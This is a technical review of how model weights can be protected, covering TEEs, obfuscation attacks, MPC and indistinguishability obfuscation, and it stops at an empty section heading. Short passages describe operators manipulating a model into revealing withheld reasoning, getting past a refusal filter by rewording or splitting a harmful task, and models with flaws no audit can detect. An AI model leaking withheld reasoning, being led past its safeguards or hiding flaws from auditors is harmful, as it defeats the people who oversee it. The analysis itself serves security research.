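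How much a trusted execution environment (TEE) slows a model down depends mainly on whether it includes a GPU. The first version of SGX, Intel's TEE, had less than 128 megabytes of usable memory. Later server versions allow up to 512 gigabytes, but the arithmetic still runs on a CPU. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that language-model inference shielded by a TEE has an average latency 112 times the normal figure. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode that extends the protection to the GPU. This avoids most of the slowdown because the multiplications run on the GPU as usual. However, few customers own such hardware, and hardly any phones, cars or laptops contain it.

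### Splitting a model between a TEE and an ordinary GPU

Many researchers have therefore tried to keep only the operations that need little computation in the TEE and send the large matrix multiplications to an unprotected GPU. Suppose a layer multiplies an input X by a secret weight matrix W. The TEE gives the GPU a disguised matrix W′, the GPU returns XW′, and the TEE works out XW from the result.

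The obvious disguise is to add a matrix R of random numbers, so that W′ = W + R. But the TEE then has to subtract XR, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. So designers use disguises that take less work to remove. They shuffle the columns of W, multiply each column by a secret number, or add a mask with a simple structure, such as a low-rank mask, which is the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying one input vector by it takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while removing a mask of rank 16 takes about 131,000.

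But the structure that makes these disguises quick to compute also leaks information. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each column of W as an arrow in a high-dimensional space. Shuffling the columns reorders the arrows, and scaling changes their lengths, but neither changes the line along which an arrow points. A sparse mask alters only a few entries, and a low-rank mask alters the arrows only within a small subspace. Owners also often build a proprietary model by fine-tuning a public one, so an attacker can compare the disguised weights with public weights that are close to the originals.

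Zhou and colleagues' attack, called Collapse, lines up several disguised versions of the same weights, removes as much of the masking as it can, and repairs the rest by training on a small set of the model's answers. It produced close imitations of protected models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It exposed a weakness shared by several designs published at leading conferences in 2025. These included LoRO, which had reported a latency of only 1.49 times normal, and ArrowCloak, which *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had proposed after breaking earlier schemes that shuffled and scaled columns. Zhou and colleagues also proposed two new disguises, which on average reduced the attack to about what someone could achieve with queries alone. They tested these only against the original version of Collapse, and they explicitly do not claim that the new design is secure in general.

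Hiding the inputs to the GPU as well can cause a different failure. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, studied a system in which the TEE adds a random vector m to each input before sending it out, and later subtracts mW from the result. If every m is fresh and uniformly random, this is a one-time pad, which hides the input perfectly. But computing mW each time is too slow. A practical system prepares K random vectors m₁, …, m_K in advance, stores the products m₁W, …, m_KW, and forms each new mask as a combination:

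m = α₁m₁ + … + α_Km_K, so mW = α₁(m₁W) + … + α_K(m_KW).

The coefficients α are new each time, but every mask lies in the same K-dimensional subspace, while the inputs have thousands of dimensions. An attacker who records enough traffic can work out the subspace and remove the masks. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, in about six minutes, and showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. Their attack does not rely on any flaw in the TEE, so more secure chips would not prevent it.

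Another approach trains the decoys along with the model. *Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) adds redundant layers to the part of the network that runs on the GPU. The keys that select the real path stay in the TEE. Without them, accuracy on a ten-category image test fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. The design also resisted attackers who retrained the exposed part with up to a tenth of the original training data. This is a good result against a strong attacker, but it covers only the attacks the designers tried.

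*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, reports that, in general, schemes with security guarantees are slow because they keep going back to the TEE, and the fast ones are insecure.

### Keeping the weights on a server

An owner who never ships the weights avoids all these attacks. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, distinguish customers who legally receive a copy of the model and then misuse it from customers of a pay-per-query service, who must first steal one. Distillation still works against such a service, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) recommends query limits as a first line of defence.

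Custody protects the weights from customers, but not from the owner's staff or an intruder who gets into the owner's network. The reported assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that even leading developers cannot reliably keep out a capable state. Custody also does not hide the customer's inputs from the owner.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can hide the weights and the inputs at the same time. Several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's secrets. In one common method, the owner splits each weight into random shares. Suppose the weight is 37 and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. The owner gives one server a random number, say 82, and gives another server 55, because 82 + 55 = 137, which leaves 37. Neither server can learn anything about the weight from its share alone. To multiply the weight by 3, each server triples its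 share, getting 46 and 65. These add up to 111, which leaves 11, as does 3 × 37.

It gets harder when the input is secret too. If the servers hold shares w₁ and w₂ of a weight and x₁ and x₂ of an input, the product is

(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂.

Neither server can compute the two middle terms alone, so the servers have to exchange masked messages. A neural network needs huge numbers of these products, and the non-linear steps between its layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, take still more communication. Bai and colleagues judge the resulting delays impractical for real-time use. Fully homomorphic encryption needs far less communication, but Drean and colleagues put its slowdown at three to seven orders of magnitude.

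A well-designed MPC protocol comes with a proof, but the proof assumes that the parties do not all collude. If one attacker controls both servers in the example, they can add the shares and recover every weight. The owner could run one server and the customer the other, which rules out collusion for practical purposes, but the owner must then take part in every query, so the customer cannot run the model alone.

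### What a security proof would add, and what it would leave out

Disguising a model protects it only until someone finds a better attack. The protection from a trusted execution environment depends on the manufacturer, and keeping the model on a server depends on the owner's ability to guard that server. With a proof of security, the owner could rely instead on the difficulty of a stated mathematical problem.

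ModelObfuscator and ArrowCloak both tested their designs against known attacks, and both designs were broken within about a year. Such testing cannot rule out an attack that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a security proof covers every efficient attacker as long as its hardness assumptions hold. The proof's main step, a reduction, turns any efficient attack into a solution to a problem assumed to be hard.

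Probably only a handful of people have ever tried to break any given model obfuscator. Many cryptographers have worked on problems such as learning with errors (LWE), which asks for the solution of linear equations with small random errors added, because many schemes depend on them. An owner whose scheme reduces to LWE also benefits from that work.

For a model on a customer's machine, iO would have another advantage over a TEE. The definition of iO assumes that the attacker has the whole obfuscated program, so side channels and physical probes would reveal nothing more. The machine would also hold no manufacturer's key to steal.

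Assumptions sometimes fail outright. SIKE, a candidate for the American post-quantum encryption standard, relied on a problem that had looked hard for a decade. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core.

A proof by itself also does not determine how large the keys must be. Suppose the best known method for solving a problem takes 2^128 steps, and a reduction turns an attack of T steps into a solution that takes 2^40 × T steps. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^88 steps. An owner who wants to rule out all attacks of fewer than 2^128 steps has to use a harder instance of the problem, which makes the scheme bigger and slower. Without that change, the theorem is still true but does not guarantee the security the owner wants.

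The proof also covers only the scheme on paper, and the software may not match it. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty change to Debian's version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, left fewer than 33,000 possible keys of each type and size, so attackers could try them all even though the underlying mathematics was sound. The reused masks that Saini and colleagues exploited are a similar case, because the one-time pad is provably secure only with a fresh mask each time. Software for iO would be large and complicated, and a bug in its random-number generator could expose the model.

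Mistakes would also be harder to correct with obfuscation. A company can fix a flaw in its server the same day it finds it, and chip makers can sometimes send out an update, but the owner of an obfuscated model cannot recall copies already handed out. Anyone who keeps the file can wait for someone to find the bug or disprove the assumption, so the protection has to last as long as the weights are worth stealing.

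## What would indistinguishability obfuscation hide in a model, and what would it leave exposed?

Suppose an owner obfuscates a trained network M and publishes the file iO(M) without access controls. Anyone can run the file, copy it and pass it on, because obfuscation leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. The owner hopes that nobody can extract the weights, but the definition guarantees only that the file hides them as well as any equivalent program of the same size does. If every program that behaves like M reveals M's weights, then so does iO(M).

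iO hides the order in which the owner stored the neurons within a layer, because shuffling them together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the model's answers. In many networks it also hides the scale of the weights, because doubling those that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out leaves the answers unchanged. Hiding these details does little to protect the model, since a thief could use any of these versions equally well.

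The definition covers only programs whose outputs match in every bit. Computers round floating-point numbers after each addition, so adding them in a different order can change the last digit of an answer. Models that compute with whole numbers avoid this problem. But two networks trained from different random starting points will disagree on some inputs even if they are equally accurate, so the definition does not require their obfuscations to look alike.

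### Weights that queries reveal

For some models the weights cannot stay hidden at all. A linear model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d.

Setting x₁ to 1 and every other input to 0 gives the output w₁. Doing the same for each input in turn reveals all d weights in d queries, so a credit-scoring formula with 20 inputs takes 20 queries. Every program that computes f gives the same outputs on those queries, so no obfuscator can hide the weights.

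Deep networks are harder to read in this way, but some can still be read. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. If someone gradually changes the input to one of these networks, the output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, when the line bends. The position of the bend and the change in slope reveal information about that neuron's weights. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov used these bends to recover a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries, in under an hour. They could not recover the order and scale of the neurons, which are exactly what iO provably hides. In 2024 Carlini and a larger group recovered one complete layer of two OpenAI language models through the company's public interface, for less than $20. Nobody has published a way to recover all the weights of a large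 language model from its answers.

Theory does not settle how much iO hides in a model, because networks can compute anything that circuits can. A neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1), for example, acts as an AND gate when x and y are bits. Some networks therefore compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient attacker can reproduce from queries. Others compute the vault-and-tester program, whose secrets anyone can extract from any version of its code. Trained models presumably fall between these extremes, but no general theorem guarantees that iO hides their weights. An owner who publishes iO(M) gets the best protection that any obfuscator could give, but does not know how strong that protection is.

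### A model locked by one token

The guarantee is much clearer for a model that does nothing without a secret token. The owner picks a random token s of λ bits and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into y = PRG(s), which is 2λ bits long. The owner then builds the circuit

C(x, p) = M(x) if PRG(p) = y, and 0 otherwise,

and publishes iO(C). The circuit contains y but not s. An efficient attacker who does not have s learns nothing from the file except the size of M and the lengths of its inputs and outputs.

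To prove this, suppose the owner replaces y with a truly random string of 2λ bits. No efficient attacker can detect the change, because an attacker that could would also provide a way to break the generator. Given a string of unknown origin, one could build C around it, obfuscate C, and use the attacker's output to tell whether the string is truly random.

A random y almost certainly has no matching token. There are only 2^λ tokens, so the generator produces at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings. The chance that a random y is one of them is at most 1/2^λ, or about 3 in 10^39 when λ = 128. If y has no matching token, C returns 0 on every input. It then computes the same function as Z, a circuit that contains no model, always returns 0 and is padded to the same size as C. By the definition of iO, no efficient attacker can distinguish iO(C) from iO(Z).

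Adding up the two steps gives, for any efficient attacker D,

|Pr[D(iO(C)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(Z)) = 1]| ≤ ε_PRG + 1/2^λ + ε_iO,

where C is the owner's real circuit, ε_PRG is the best chance of telling the generator's output from a random string, and ε_iO is the best chance of telling apart obfuscations of equivalent circuits. All three terms are negligible. The result holds even if the attacker already has a copy of M and only wants to know whether the file contains it.

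This proof applies to a real model and doesn't assume that the weights are hard to learn. But if the owner used ordinary encryption on the weights, with s as the key, the file would also reveal only its size to people who lack s.

A related tool, lockable obfuscation, has the same limitation. Waters and two co-authors introduced it in 2017 and proved it secure under LWE. It hides a program P, a message and a lock value, and releases the message on any input x for which P(x) equals the lock value. If the message is a set of weights, anyone who opens the lock gets the weights unencrypted. iO is worth the extra computation only if it protects the model from people who have the token.

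### What changes once someone has the token

A customer who has s can check that PRG(s) = y, so the proof fails at the step that replaces y with a random string. The customer can also fix p = s in the obfuscated circuit to get a program that computes M on every input. The weights are then as well hidden as they would be in iO(M), so the best-possible guarantee still applies.

The token also works for every input and on every machine, so a customer who posts the file and the token online has in effect published the model. The owner could give each customer a file with a different y, so that a leaked token identifies the customer who leaked it. This would discourage sharing but not prevent it, and the owner could not revoke a leaked token, because the file runs without connecting to a server.

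An expiry date or a limit on the number of queries would help, but a circuit has no clock or memory to enforce either. Sora and Enrico point out in *MachinaIO*, a proposal to build a practical implementation, that iO obfuscates stateless programs. If the user supplies the date, they can supply an old one, and even if the owner signs each date, the user can keep submitting an old date with its signature. The user can also reset a counter stored next to the file by restoring a backup. Sora and Enrico suggest keeping the changing information on Ethereum, a public blockchain, but then the program has to rely on outside evidence. A trusted execution environment could also keep a counter, but that would mean trusting the hardware again.

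Cheng and colleagues offer a way to catch unauthorised use after it happens. Before release, the owner trains the model to give particular responses to a set of secret test questions. The owner later puts some of those questions to services that might be running the model. If a service hides a fraction α of its queries from the owner, then n test questions expose it with probability

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

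Asking 300 questions gives about a 95% chance of catching a service that hides 1% of its queries. Cheng and colleagues found that a model with about seven billion parameters could learn roughly a thousand such questions with little loss of accuracy. The method only works against people who offer the model to the public, so it cannot detect a company that uses a leaked copy privately.

### A separate permission for every input

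Cheng and colleagues' main proposal avoids a reusable token. The owner signs the fingerprint h(x) of each approved input x, and the circuit checks the signature σ:

C₀(x, σ) = M(x) if σ is the owner's valid signature on h(x), and a constant otherwise.

A customer who shares a signature lets others get the answer to one question. By the theorem, iO and an unforgeable signature scheme are enough to build an OML model, the paper's name for a model that people can download but can use properly only with the owner's permission. For this restriction to hold, nobody must be able to forge a permission or recover the unlocked model.

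Forgery is easier to rule out. Checking a signature takes only the owner's public verification key, so the obfuscated file contains no secret that would help an attacker forge one. An attacker could build such a file from that key and any model, so if the file made forgery possible, the attacker could forge signatures without the owner's help.

To show that nobody can recover the model M, the proof uses a second circuit, C₁, which has the same size and behaviour as C₀ but whose signature check and model nobody can separate. An attack that extracts M from iO(C₀) would also let anyone who has C₁ extract M, by the same reasoning that makes iO the best possible obfuscation. This would contradict the claim that the check and the model in C₁ can't be separated.

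The argument is valid if C₁ exists. Cheng and colleagues say that the check in C₁ is inseparable "by construction", but they give no construction. C₁ would itself be a secure locked model, so assuming it exists comes close to assuming the conclusion. The argument shows only that if some circuit of the right size locks M securely, then so does iO(C₀). This is the best-possible guarantee again, and it does not show that any particular model can be locked.

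The single-token proof doesn't work here because it relied on a random y having no matching token, whereas an ordinary signature scheme has a valid signature for every message. C₀ therefore never becomes equivalent to a constant circuit. Differing-inputs obfuscation would be enough, since nobody without the signing key can find an input on which C₀ differs from a constant. But these circuits differ on a huge number of inputs that are all hard to find, and Garg and his colleagues gave reasons to doubt that such obfuscation is possible in that situation.

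A different kind of permission does allow a proof, but a very long one. Suppose the circuit contains the secret key k of a pseudorandom function F, and the permission for x is F(k, x). The circuit accepts p as permission for x if PRG(p) = PRG(F(k, x)). Suppose also that two models, M₀ and M₁, are the same size, and a customer has permissions only for inputs on which they agree. The proof changes the file for M₀ into the file for M₁ by going through every possible input and switching M₀'s answer to M₁'s, one input at a time.

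For an input t on which the models disagree, the proof replaces k with a punctured key, which computes F everywhere except at t, and stores PRG(F(k, t)) separately. The circuit behaves as before, so iO hides the change. Since the punctured key reveals nothing useful about F(k, t), the proof can then swap the stored value for a random string. Almost certainly no permission for t now exists, so the circuit's answer at t makes no difference and the proof can switch it. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters introduced this way of combining punctured keys with iO in 2013.

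Once the proof has gone through every input, it shows that the customer cannot tell M₀ from M₁. An attacker therefore cannot distinguish the owner's model from another model of the same size that gives the same answers to the questions the attacker has paid for. This is close to what an owner would want.

The number of steps makes the scheme hard to secure. An input of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each step gives the attacker a small additional chance of success, so the chance at each step must be far below 1/2ⁿ to keep the total small. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 131,000 has 17,000 bits, so every component of the scheme would need to be enormously harder to break than the usual 128-bit standard requires. The permission must also depend on the whole input. If it depended only on a short fingerprint of the input, the customer could use one permission for every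 input with that fingerprint. Cheng and colleagues' proof avoids this chain of steps only because it takes C₁ as given.

An owner who approves every query might not need iO. In *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2012), the owner publishes a disguised program and issues a token for each input. Whoever holds both can compute the answer but learns nothing else about the program. The security proof assumes only LWE. The token grows with the depth of the circuit but not with its size, so issuing one can take much less work than running a large model.

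But the owner has to encrypt x to make the token, and so sees the customer's input. The fingerprint in Cheng and colleagues' scheme was meant to prevent this. The owner could also compute the answer and send that back instead of a token. *Implementing Token-Based Obfuscation under (Ring) LWE* (Chen, Genise and colleagues, 2018) presents working versions for linear functions, for tests of whether several bits have required values, and for branching programs, which follow a fixed chart of states as they read their input. A neural network is far larger than any of these.

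### Copying a model through its answers

An obfuscated file that revealed nothing beyond the model's answers would still reveal the answers, and a competitor can train another model on them. Cheng and colleagues derive a limit on how many permitted queries are compatible with preventing this. Suppose a copy counts as a success if its error is at most ε, and the owner accepts at most a probability δ that someone makes one. The number of queries N must then satisfy

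N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d measures how rich a family of models the copier has to search and c is a constant. Above the limit, an attacker with enough computing power can learn a copy. Below it, the owner is not necessarily safe. For a large network, d is typically at least about as large as the number of weights. With ten billion weights, an error of 0.1 and c = 1, the limit would be about a trillion queries.

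Companies that distil models seem to need far fewer queries, probably because they start with a capable model of their own and want only certain skills from the other one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). The campaigns concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

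The practice dates to at least late 2024, according to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory says that DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the methods had become more elaborate over the following year, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI said Chinese developers had moved on from collecting models' written-out reasoning to systems that also generate synthetic data, clean it and train the new model on preferences between answers.

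These accounts come from the American developers and their government, and both have an interest in the dispute. The number of queries is also weak evidence of how good the resulting copy was. But nobody involved needed the weights. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who extracted "protected reasoning", a model's internal record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. They manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

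A server at least gives the owner some defences. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, account details and patterns in the requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, the company's countermeasures include stricter identity checks for the kinds of account copiers tend to abuse and tools that detect coordinated accounts. Copiers can still get around these defences. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its queries with those of ordinary customers, and The Hacker News quotes Anthropic as saying that when it bans an account, a new one replaces it.

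None of this is possible with a file that runs offline. The owner sees no traffic and has no account to close, and only the speed of the user's machine limits the rate of queries. At one query per second, 16 million queries take 185 days on one computer and less than two days on a hundred. For now, an obfuscated model would run far too slowly for this, which would itself limit copying. Any research that made obfuscated models fast enough to be useful would also make them easier to distil.

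Requiring a permission for each input would let the owner count queries and cap them. But if the owner sees only fingerprints of the inputs, nobody can inspect the inputs themselves for signs of distillation. Several customers can also pool their answers.

A distilled copy is also an ordinary, unprotected network, so its new owner can read, edit and publish the weights. Anthropic warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

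### Training data and harmful answers

A model's answers can reveal its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so the attacker can compare the model's confidence on that record with its confidence on similar ones. Language models also sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 such passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

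An owner can reduce this leak by returning a single answer instead of a probability for every possible answer, or by adding carefully chosen noise during training so that no single record has much influence. Obfuscation cannot reduce it because both measures change what the model computes, and obfuscation is designed to preserve that.

The same limit applies to misuse. If M gives useful instructions for an attack on a computer network, so does iO(M). The owner could build in a filter F and obfuscate the circuit

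C(x) = M(x) if F accepts x, and a refusal otherwise.

Obfuscation should make this filter harder to delete than the safeguards on an ordinary published model. Proving this is difficult for the same reason as with the signature check, because there may be no equivalent circuit in which the filter and the model are inseparable.

An attacker may be able to get past the filter without deleting it. Filters are imperfect, and someone with the file can try any number of rewordings without anybody noticing. They can also split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. An owner who finds such a gap cannot correct the filter in copies that people already have.

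Obfuscation would also prevent some uses that people value in open models. Cheng and colleagues want users to be able to improve a model on their own machines, either by fine-tuning it or by retrieving documents and adding them to the input. Adding documents still works with an obfuscated model if they fit in the input. Fine-tuning normally requires access to the weights, so a hospital could not adapt the model to its own records in the usual way.

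### What auditors would lose

Regulators, customers and independent researchers sometimes want to examine a model's workings as well as its answers. With the weights, they can trace which parts of a network produce an answer, look for memorised personal data, or test how easily further training removes a safeguard. iO would prevent all of this because it obscures the program from everyone who has the file, whether they are a researcher or a thief.

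Auditors could still run the obfuscated model as often as they liked. In one respect this is better than testing a model on a company's server, because the company cannot secretly replace the file after the test. But tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and *Spoofing Generalization* (2021) uses iO to show that, in principle, a model could have flaws that no efficient examination could detect.

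One remedy is to let an auditor inspect the plain model before the owner obfuscates it. To prove that the published file comes from the model that passed inspection, the owner can give the auditor the random bits that the obfuscator used. The obfuscator always produces the same file from the same circuit and random bits, so the auditor can run it again and check that the two files are identical.

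Giving an auditor the plain weights creates one more place from which someone could steal them, and everyone else has to trust the auditor. The random bits used in the obfuscation would also have to stay secret, since they could help an attacker undo it. In theory, the owner could instead publish a succinct proof that the file is an obfuscation of a model that passed a specified list of tests. Nobody would have to trust an auditor, but the proof could only cover properties that somebody had already turned into a precise test. Researchers who study open models often find problems that nobody had thought to test for, and they would lose the access they need to find them.

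## How is it built from well-studied assumptions?

All of this requires an efficient obfuscator. The 2013 candidate relied on multilinear maps, and attacks on those maps undermined it. The construction that replaced it in 2020 used pairings on elliptic curves, which cryptographers had studied for about twenty years. A pairing can do far less than a multilinear map, so most of the construction reduces the problem to one a pairing can handle.

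### The first candidate: a program as a chain of matrices

In 2013 Sanjam Garg and five colleagues began by turning the circuit into a branching program, a fixed sequence of steps. Each step reads one input bit and uses that bit's value to pick one of two matrices. To run the program, the user multiplies the chosen matrices in order. The output is 0 if the product is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged, and 1 otherwise.

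Computing the AND of two bits, x and y, takes four steps. Let A be the matrix that swaps the first two of three objects, B the matrix that swaps the last two, and I the identity matrix.

| Step | Bit read | Matrix if the bit is 0 | Matrix if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | I | A |
| 2 | y | I | B |
| 3 | x | I | A |
| 4 | y | I | B |

If y = 0, only the two A's can appear, and they cancel because swapping twice restores the order. If x = 0, the B's cancel in the same way. If both bits are 1, the product is ABAB, and the four swaps take the order 1 2 3 to 2 1 3, 2 3 1, 3 2 1 and finally 3 1 2. This differs from the original order, so the output is 1.

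David Barrington proved in the 1980s that nesting this trick, with matrices that permute five objects instead of three, can compute any circuit. A circuit of depth d may need a chain of 4^d steps, so the method is efficient only for shallow circuits. For deeper ones, Garg and his colleagues used fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). The user runs the encrypted circuit, and a small obfuscated program decrypts the answer after checking that the user ran the right computation. Both the decryption and the check have only logarithmic depth, as Lin notes in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Constant-Degree Graded Encoding Schemes*.

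The chain hides nothing yet. The obfuscator first picks random invertible matrices R₁, R₂ and R₃ and inserts them between the steps so that they cancel:

(M₁R₁⁻¹)(R₁M₂R₂⁻¹)(R₂M₃R₃⁻¹)(R₃M₄) = M₁M₂M₃M₄.

The four disguised matrices for one input reveal only their product. But the user has both matrices for every step and can combine them inconsistently. In the AND program, they could set x = 1 at step 1 and x = 0 at step 3. With y = 0, the product is then A, which no real input produces. To prevent this, Garg and his colleagues multiplied each matrix by a random number and added a parallel dummy chain. The numbers in the two chains match only if the user keeps the same value for each input bit throughout.

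Finally, the obfuscator hides every matrix entry with a multilinear map, which turns a number a into an encoding [a]. A user can add encodings, multiply them up to a fixed number of times (the degree), and test whether the final result is zero, but should be unable to do anything else. The user multiplies out both chains, subtracts one result from the other, and learns from the zero test only whether the program outputs 0 or 1.

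### How zero tests leaked the secrets

The 2013 maps added random noise to each encoding, and the zero test did not remove all of it. A toy version with whole numbers shows the problem. Let the public modulus q be 10,007, and let g = 7, h = 3 and z be secret. The encoding of a is

(a + rg)/z mod q,

where r is a small random number, different for each encoding. To test for zero, the user multiplies by a public value, hz/g mod q, and gets ha/g + hr mod q.

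If a = 0 and r = 4, the result is 12. If a = 1 and r = 4, the result is 1,442, because dividing by 7 modulo 10,007 usually gives a large number. A small result therefore indicates that a = 0.

But 12 is exactly h × r. Because it is smaller than q, reducing it modulo q leaves it unchanged, so the user has an ordinary equation in the secrets h and r. Three encodings of zero with r = 4, 5 and 7 give 12, 15 and 21, whose greatest common divisor is h = 3. The real maps used polynomials or far larger integers, and users could test only complete products, so real attacks needed more algebra, but they exploited the same leak.

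In 2015 Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues used such equations to recover all the secrets of one leading map from public encodings of zero. The following year Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry attacked obfuscators directly. They found two programs with identical behaviour whose obfuscations an efficient algorithm could tell apart, which iO forbids. Their attack ran the obfuscated program on many inputs and put the leftover values into a polynomial that equalled zero for one program but not the other. In 2017 Yilei Chen, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi broke the original 2013 candidate when it was applied to programs with a particular structure. In 2018 Alice Pellet-Mary gave a quantum attack on obfuscators designed to withstand such attacks.

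Jain and colleagues describe repeated cycles of attacks and fixes in this period. They add that for most of these constructions, nobody knew of a simple assumption about the maps that would imply security, and the designers had just conjectured that the whole scheme was secure.

Other researchers tried to lower the degree of the maps they needed. In earlier schemes, the degree grew with the size of the program. Lin reduced it to a constant in 2016, and later work reduced it to three. But the only candidates for a degree-three map were the ones already under attack. For degree two, cryptographers already had pairings, which add no noise, so a zero test leaves none behind.

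### Functional encryption and a tree of ciphertexts

Reducing the degree to two required a different approach, based on functional encryption (FE). In FE, a key for a function f lets its holder compute f(X) from an encryption of X but learn nothing else about X.

An owner could encrypt a circuit C and issue a key for the function "evaluate the circuit at x", but would need a separate key for every x. In 2015 Prabhanjan Ananth and Abhishek Jain, and independently Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Functional Encryption*, showed how to do this with roughly one key per input bit.

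For a circuit C with n input bits, the obfuscated file contains one ciphertext and n + 1 function keys. The ciphertext encrypts C together with an empty string. Decrypting it with the first key produces two new ciphertexts, one containing C and the string 0, the other containing C and the string 1. The user keeps the one that matches their first input bit and decrypts it with the second key, which again produces two ciphertexts, each with one more bit. After n rounds, the user has a ciphertext that contains C and the complete input x, and decrypting it with the last key gives C(x).

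To evaluate an obfuscated AND on the input 10, the user decrypts the root ciphertext to get ciphertexts for 0 and 1. Decrypting the one for 1 gives ciphertexts for 10 and 11, and decrypting the one for 10 with the last key gives the output, 0. The complete tree has seven ciphertexts, but the file contains only the root. With 100 input bits, the tree would have more than 10^30 ciphertexts, but the user would need only 101 decryptions and would create only the ciphertexts on or next to a single path.

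Encryption needs random bits, so each ciphertext also contains a short seed. The function stretches the seed with a pseudorandom generator (PRG) to get the random bits for the two new ciphertexts and a new seed for each. The user never sees these seeds. This means an encryption algorithm runs inside every decryption. Suegami's *Diamond iO* (2025) identifies this as a computationally heavy step that a newer lattice design avoids.

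The recursion works only if the FE scheme is compact. In a fully compact scheme, the time to encrypt X depends on the length of X and the security parameter, but not on the size of the function later applied to it. A weaker condition is enough: the time may grow with the function's output length m, but only as m^(1−ε) for some constant ε > 0. Without compactness, a ciphertext might be as long as the output of its function. That output consists of two ciphertexts from the next level, so the ciphertexts at each level would be at least twice as long as those at the level below. For 100 input bits, the ciphertext at the root would be at least 2^100 times as long as one at the bottom.

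### Why a slight saving is enough

An obfuscator with unlimited time can achieve perfect security by publishing C's truth table, which is the same for all equivalent circuits but has 2^n entries, one for each input. Suppose an obfuscator does only slightly better and produces a file of size

2^((1−ε)n) × a polynomial in λ and the size of C.

Cryptographers call this exponentially efficient obfuscation, or XiO. For n = 40 and ε = 0.1, it shrinks the exponential part from about 1.1 trillion to 69 billion, which is still far too large to be useful. But the lecture notes *IO Construction* show how to turn any such saving into full iO.

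The construction again uses a binary tree, but with an obfuscated program at each node. A node's program takes a short input, consisting of one bit b and a position j. It outputs the j-th bit of the obfuscated program for the child that b selects. If each child is T bits long, the node's truth table has 2T entries. Obfuscating the node with XiO therefore gives a file of about

K × (2T)^(1−ε) bits,

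where K collects the polynomial factors.

Suppose ε = 1/2 and the constants combine to give 100 × √T. Starting from T = 1, the sizes going up the tree are 100, then 1,000, 3,162, 5,623 and 7,499. They approach 10,000 but never exceed it, however tall the tree is. For a smaller ε the limit is higher, but still polynomial in λ and the size of C. Without any saving, the size would at least double at each level.

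The size of a node's own circuit must also not depend on T, or K would grow from level to level. The construction in the notes ensures this with a garbled circuit, a computation rewritten so that a small circuit can produce any one bit of the rewritten version.

The notes assume that the XiO obfuscator also runs in less time than it takes to write out the truth table. In that case, the only extra assumption needed is that one-way functions exist. If only the output is shorter than the truth table, the known proofs also need learning with errors (LWE).

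The security proof replaces C₀ with C₁ one level at a time, starting at the bottom of the tree. At each level it has to go through an exponential number of nodes, and the possible advantage of an attacker grows accordingly. The total loss is a factor of

2^n × 2^(n−1) × … × 2 = 2^(n(n+1)/2),

or 2^5050 when n = 100. An ordinary negligible advantage is not necessarily small enough to cancel this. The proof therefore assumes subexponential security, which means that for some constant γ > 0, no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than 2^(−λ^γ). The owner can then choose λ large enough that λ^γ exceeds n². Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that ordinary security of their assumptions already gives functional encryption, but they need the subexponential version to reach iO.

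### What is left to encrypt

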